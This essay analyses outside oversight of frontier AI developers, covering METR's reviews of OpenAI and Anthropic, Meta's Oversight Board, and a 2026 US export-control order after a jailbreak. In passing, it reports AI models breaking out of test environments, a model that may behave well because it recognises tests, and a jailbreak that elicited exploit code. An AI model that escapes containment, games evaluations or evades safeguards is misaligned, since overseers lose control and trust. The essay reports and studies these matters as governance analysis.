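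Supporters of earlier authority want outsiders to do the checking from inside the companies. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. That month, the state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to negotiate a shared framework for pacing development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted this in addition to government action because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

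Three kinds of evidence would help settle the disagreement. The first is data on where serious incidents begin. The escapes from test environments in 2026 support outside authority over decisions made before the release decision, but they are few, and public incidents may be easier to count than internal ones. If companies had to report public and internal incidents under the same definition, a few years of reports would show how much harm a release veto could not prevent.

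Another question is whether evaluators can catch violations. Anthropic's 14-day wait would make a good test. With management's agreement, a few employees could secretly stage 20 small breaches, such as using a new model for capabilities research on day five. A legal waiting period would look enforceable if METR's evaluators found 18 of them, but it would depend mostly on the company's honesty if they found four.

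The accuracy of forecasts matters most for a veto over training. Before each large training run, independent assessors could record which dangerous tasks they expected the model to complete, then compare those predictions with its results after training. If the predictions were usually right, officials would have fair grounds for blocking a run. If they were often wrong, it would make more sense to let the company train the model in a secure environment and require outside approval before using it internally.

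## Whether influence without a veto changes what developers do

Requiring outside approval would add little if developers already changed their plans whenever a reviewer gave them a good reason. One test is to count how often developers accepted outside recommendations to do something they hadn't planned, and to note what each change affected. Rewording a report burdens a company far less than holding back a model, so an overall adoption rate can be misleading.

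Developers have published few cases in enough detail to serve as evidence. The best come from one outside review at OpenAI and a series at Anthropic, and METR took part in all of them. Meta and British listed companies have a longer record, but on different subjects.

### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI can't recall such models or stop people from removing their safeguards, so it had to consider what a criminal could turn them into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested whether even this version would stay below the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

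Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported in the model card, the technical document it issued for gpt-oss, that it had acted on 11 of them. It adopted 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent, but only 2 of the other 10.

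METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and later published its own count:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Adopted by OpenAI, on METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Extra tests | 6 | 2 |
| More information | 3 | 1 |
| Measures to reduce the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI put the total at nine. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model "High", which OpenAI listed as done and METR considered only partly addressed.

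Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data in which the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and wrote a new test of that skill using procedures that aren't available online. It also separated the questions the model refused from those it couldn't answer. These changes made the tests more likely to reveal a dangerous ability. The Safety Advisory Group still found that the model was below "High", and OpenAI released it.

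OpenAI published its reasons for refusing three urgent recommendations. It declined to rerun every test using the best of several attempts because it expected little gain. It declined a comparison with closed models because they rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks. The third recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA, a test on correcting laboratory procedures, from the criteria for "High" because it captured the real-world skill imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA measured something its other tests missed, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.

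The ProtocolQA refusal mattered most for the threshold decision. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought this one test could determine whether a model counted as "High". The retrained gpt-oss also scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, so dropping the test would have removed one of the main reasons for placing the model below the threshold. Dropping it might not have changed the result, because gpt-oss also fell short on the new laboratory test.

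METR pressed OpenAI again on its criteria after the paper came out. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but didn't share them. The reviewers had improved the measurements without learning how OpenAI used them to decide whether a threshold had been reached.

OpenAI's rules for the review also make the adoption rate look better. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that staff could carry out within 14 business days using data they could obtain, which excluded the slowest and most expensive ideas. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model, so the 50% adoption rate can't show how OpenAI would have responded to a recommendation to delay the release.

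The process came close to a comply-or-explain review, although no law required it. OpenAI told METR why it rejected each recommendation that it did not adopt. The public saw its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations, but not for rejecting the other eight. METR published its own account in October, more than two months after the release, and needed OpenAI's approval to do so under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

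### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR could criticise the company's whole argument. METR sorts its objections by severity. A "significant" objection casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's conclusion, and a "critical" one would make METR disagree with the conclusion.

In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. METR agreed with the conclusion but found parts of the argument weak. The model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limits of the model's abilities.

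METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised risk report six days later. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of these was that Anthropic's argument relied too heavily on one stage of training as the likely source of bad behaviour. Six significant and nine minor objections remained, including the concern about tests.

The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Five people gave answers other than "unlikely", and four of them changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. The fifth never answered the question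 directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic was expected to correct that sentence, so METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review, along with a minor one about a missing word. Four significant objections remained. One was that the lowest answer on the form was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. Another was that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it.

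Across the two reviews, METR dropped 3 of 13 significant objections after Anthropic revised its text or was expected to. In each case the fix was a better explanation or a more accurate sentence. Resolving most of the remaining objections would have required new experiments, a new survey or a different argument.

The timing of the reviews also affected their conclusions. According to its summary of the original review (2026), METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about automated research based on the risk report alone. It agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field. A reviewer deciding before release wouldn't have had that evidence. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have upgraded some of its objections to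 "critical". If the release had required a reviewer's sign-off, the same weaknesses that led to a few edits in an advisory review could have delayed it.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. The Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't yet used its power to demand an external review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but METR reviewed two sections anyway. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, as it could with the two earlier reviews, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

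### A dispute over a threshold

The other review of the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and concerned a threshold decision. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

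METR had much better access this time, but readers of its findings did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, but without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether METR or Anthropic interpreted it better.

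In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further than the official review and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and hadn't seen the unredacted assessment. That week, Anthropic had written in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it activated part of its safety policy at around the same time.

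METR may have influenced this. Its staff had spent months inside Anthropic and could have changed minds there before publishing anything. But Anthropic was also watching its own research accelerate, and before METR's review came out, it had already told investors that it might soon reach the threshold. The public record is consistent with either explanation.

Another episode provides clearer evidence of influence, even though METR hadn't yet recommended anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its models. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, Anthropic discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

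Outside reviewers may also have affected how companies monitor their models. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI widened its coverage. METR had recommended in March that Anthropic monitor close to 100%, instead of 10%, of internal work done through its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic later said it had introduced more thorough monitoring, but its models' break-ins would have been reason enough.

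### Release decisions

None of these reviews is known to have stopped or delayed a release. But the reviewers never advised against releasing a model, so the reviews don't show that developers ignore such advice. OpenAI kept the question of whether to release gpt-oss out of METR's review. Opus 4.6 was already public when METR examined it, and METR agreed each time that the risk was low.

OpenAI delayed Astra and Anthropic delayed its next model, both to improve safety, but neither delay is known to have followed a recommendation from an outside reviewer.

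A useful test would require a reviewer to examine a model before release and publicly advise the developer to wait. If the developer released the model anyway, outsiders could at least compare the warning with what happened next. Such cases will be rare as long as developers choose what reviewers examine and when they start.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta offers a closer comparison between advice and binding power because one outside body, the Oversight Board, has both. Meta created the board to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and the board began accepting cases in October 2020. Meta must obey its ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta only has to respond to these publicly, normally within 60 days.

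A 2023 case shows the difference between a binding order and a recommendation. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened political opponents with violence in a Facebook video. Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video, and Meta complied, as it was required to. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta was free to refuse and did, explaining that a suspension would be inconsistent with its policies on public figures.

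By the board's own count in December 2025, though, Meta had carried out or was working on about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. Many of these improved how Meta treats its users, for instance by telling people which rule they had broken when it removed a post. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta can adopt most recommendations and still refuse those on the most sensitive matters.

In December 2022, for example, the board made 32 recommendations about "cross-check", a Meta system that gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra protection from having their posts removed. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them, 11 fully and 15 partly, said it would study one more, and rejected five. It refused to label the accounts of politicians and other public figures who received this protection, arguing that labels could make these people targets.

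The board also can't make Meta consult it before a major change. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. AI developers can rewrite their safety frameworks in the same way.

The same system would probably work less well in AI than Meta's record suggests, because Meta loses almost nothing by removing one post, while a developer could lose a great deal by delaying a frontier model. But the board publishes its recommendations and tracks what Meta does about them for years, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a comparable public record for its outside reviewers.

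### How good the explanations are

For more than 30 years, British companies have had to explain departures from the governance code. For *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and recorded whether the companies followed the code and what they wrote when they didn't. Compliance rose over the period, which suggests that having to explain put some pressure on companies. But those that departed from the code often gave standard explanations, from which shareholders could learn little about the companies' circumstances.

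Rising compliance doesn't prove that the duty to explain caused it, since investors and public opinion were also pushing companies to comply. It also doesn't show that companies were better run, because a board can add an independent director to satisfy the code and then ignore that director's advice.

Shareholders didn't always punish a poor explanation. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, found signs that investors tolerated departures from the code when a company's shares were doing well. Customers and investors might likewise overlook an AI developer's weak safety explanation because its model is excellent. If so, the developer would face the least pressure to explain well when a new model is most valuable and the reason to release it is strongest.

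OpenAI's published answers on gpt-oss were more specific than boilerplate but still gave little detail. The company wrote that rerunning all its tests would bring "limited expected additional gains" but didn't estimate those gains. A reviewer with a right of reply could have asked for the figures behind that judgement.

### Measuring the effect of advice

Even a careful count of adopted recommendations overstates a reviewer's influence if it includes things the developer would have done anyway. What matters is

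influence = recommendations adopted − those the developer would have carried out without being asked.

OpenAI adopted 11 of 22 recommendations on gpt-oss, but this 50% adoption rate may overstate the reviewers' influence. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's researchers had already planned five of the 11 changes, the reviewers would have changed its plans on only six recommendations, or 27%. Adoption rates can also understate influence. A developer that knows METR will read its risk report may run a better test beforehand, and that improvement won't appear in any list of recommendations.

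The figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own reviewers, and METR needs their cooperation to continue this work. METR may therefore leave out recommendations it expects a company to reject, which would raise the adoption rate without improving safety. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests that it doesn't avoid all conflict. But the public record covers only two developers and largely reflects one reviewer's work, so a company that refused outside review altogether might respond quite differently.

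A developer could deal with part of the problem by giving a third party a list of its planned changes before it sees the review. Later changes that weren't on the list would be better evidence of outside influence. Reviewers could also run an experiment with recommendations that aren't urgent. They might write 40, send the developer 20 chosen at random, and hold back the rest for three months. If the developer carried out 12 of the 20 it received and four of the 20 it didn't, the advice would have caused about eight changes. Reviewers shouldn't withhold urgent warnings for an experiment, so this method would reveal more about minor matters than about whether a developer would delay a release.

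## Whether a power to block holds when it is used

No outside reviewer is known to have stopped a release, but in June 2026 the US government reversed one when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both happened within a month of President Trump's executive order on early access, which called the government's role voluntary.

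### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, along with the UK AI Security Institute and private testers.

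Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. He described the technique as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that it had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

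At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

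### A doubtful legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company at once, without public rulemaking. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
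- a regulation that allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The main legal difficulty is that a person who uses Fable over the internet never receives the model. A user in Toronto gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that remote use of software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

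Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the US as an export.

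The order was also much broader than the regulation it was based on, which concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent", though it accepted that the risk from foreign military intelligence had some factual basis. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because "technology" in the export rules includes information needed to develop controlled items. Some of a model's answers might count as such information, but the letter restricted the models themselves.

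Export law also produced a remedy that didn't match the danger, because it restricted access by nationality and the Amazon technique would work for anyone. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable, while foreign engineers at Anthropic couldn't have used it to work on the repair.

### What restoration required

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This ended the controls after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July.

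Commerce published no conditions for lifting the export restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the new filter doesn't fully explain why the restrictions ended.

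Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier work, and the public doesn't know whether Commerce made any of it a condition.

The letter formally created a licensing requirement, which resembles conditional sign-off. But Anthropic had no list of conditions to meet, so the requirement worked as a binding veto until officials chose to end it.

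### GPT-5.6 and the threat behind a request

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June. The government asked it to start with a small group of partners instead, and OpenAI shared their names with officials, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI had judged Sol, the strongest version, to be below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It complied with the request but objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default".

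On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI said it complied because this was the best way to reach a wider launch within weeks. Both explanations may be true, since a company that expects officials to block its launch has good reason to cooperate.

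A threat can work even if the developer thinks officials probably won't carry it out. Suppose a 12-day limited launch would do the developer 12 units of harm and a forced shutdown would do 60. The developer should accept the limited launch if it thinks refusing would create more than a 20% chance of a shutdown, because 20% of 60 is 12. Officials therefore don't need a formal veto over releases if they have another power that could hurt the company enough.

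*What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, treats the two cases as confirmation that the June executive order had created an involuntary approval system. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether developers can still share models with other governments. If they can't, the UK's testers could lose their early access. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

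Secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, with early access to a model before an election, and refusing the Democratic National Committee the same status. Published criteria wouldn't prevent such a decision, but they would give the excluded party a basis for challenging it.

### Enough expertise to judge in time

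The company objected to the June order but complied, and the order took effect within hours. That speed would have been valuable if the jailbreak had unlocked all of Fable's hacking abilities. But officials had to decide whether it had, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised them for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

After the ban, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

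1. How much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
4. How easily someone could find or obtain it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which takes little skill. The proposal, as published in June, doesn't set a score at which the government should act, so officials and the company could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

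Officials reviewing a model would need specialists who could reproduce a jailbreak over a weekend and try it on rival models. Without them, officials would have to choose between the company's account and its accuser's. Officials would also need people to repair whatever weaknesses a model exposes. In comments on the June executive order, CNAS (2026), a think tank, questioned how the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure would manage new duties on a reduced budget.

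### More models than the reviewer can test

The June executive order allows up to 30 days of government access, which may be plenty for one model but far too little for a dozen. Suppose 12 models arrive on the same day, two of them dangerous. The reviewer has two teams, and each needs 10 days per model, so they finish six by day 30 and the other six by day 60. The teams don't know which two are dangerous, but their tests always identify a dangerous model.

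| Rule if the reviewer hasn't finished by day 30 | Models released untested | Dangerous models released, on average | Extra delay for harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release goes ahead | 6 | 1 | None |
| Release waits | 0 | 0 | 100 days in total |

If the release goes ahead, the chance that at least one dangerous model reaches the public is 1 − (6/12 × 5/11), or about 77%. The teams would find it after 10 to 30 days of use. If the release waits, the public is safe, but on average five harmless models each wait about 20 more days.

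A lasting shortage of staff would make waits much longer. If 12 new models arrived each month and staff could test only six, 36 would be waiting after half a year, and a new arrival would take about six months to reach the front of the queue. Officials would then face strong pressure to shorten the tests, and could end up approving models carelessly despite the strict rule.

Two extra teams would solve the problem, because four teams could test all 12 models in 30 days. A cheaper option is to screen the models quickly on arrival, test the most worrying first and make only those wait for a result. This works only if the screening usually ranks the dangerous models near the top.

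Under the order's voluntary scheme, a developer can release a model unless it has agreed to wait. OpenAI waited for the government's approval to release GPT-5.6, which reversed that default even though the published rules had not changed.

### Remedies that still work after release

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because people used it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. As Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights.

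In the example above, suppose the reviewer finds the dangerous model after 20 days of public use. An order to withdraw it limits the exposure to those 20 days if the model is hosted, but the exposure continues indefinitely if its weights are public. The AI Kill Switch Act, reported in July by DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), would face the same difficulty with downloaded copies. A default that lets releases go ahead is therefore much riskier for open-weight models, and the power to block them has to apply before publication.

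Blocking publication is legally harder in the US. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the power used against Fable might not cover a published model. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate published models. Courts may also treat model weights as speech. Vagle (2026) considers that question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Those protections would normally include clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a court, all of which were missing in June.

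When a developer hosts its model, the government can impose milder remedies than a shutdown. It could order the developer to block one technique, restrict risky features to verified users or send suspicious requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic already does with Fable. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) complains that the US has no standard process for choosing a proportionate remedy. Such a process would make officials more likely to act early, since a mistake would do less damage.

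### Review by a court

The first known legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the law protects a model and its answers as informational materials.

Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so even a quick victory in court would have saved Legion only a few days. An article in Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate a compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. But the government could impose a short ban and lift it before a court ruled.

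The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most of the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies. Challengers can still argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, but it is harder to argue simply that the evidence was poor, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

Weak legal authority can also make a veto less reliable for the government. Nobody knows whether the June order would have survived if Anthropic had fought it for months. A statute that clearly covered hosted models would make justified orders harder to overturn. On the day of the ban, Anthropic repeated its call for a statutory power, with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

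### Coverage of rival developers

Blocking one model protects the public only from what people can't do with the models that remain:

risk removed = risk with the blocked model − risk with the best alternative.

In Anthropic's tests, eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also produce the exploit from the Amazon report. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on comparable models. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to another model immediately.

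Mythos was different because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But only selected defenders had access to it, so the block took it away from people who were using it to fix such flaws.

Selective enforcement also makes the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described repeated interventions at individual companies without clear rules. If Commerce had tested every comparable model and restricted those that failed, Anthropic would have had less reason to suspect a grudge, and attackers would have had fewer other models to use.

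### The California lawsuit

A court could also block several developers at once. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

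An injunction would bind five competitors at once and apply before release, avoiding two weaknesses of the June order. The judge would also have to give reasons, and the companies could appeal. But private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law normally have to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm hasn't happened yet. The court would also need to define "most advanced", decide what would make a model safe enough for work to resume, and find experts to check compliance. Chinese developers could still continue, and an appeal court could suspend the injunction while it considered the case.
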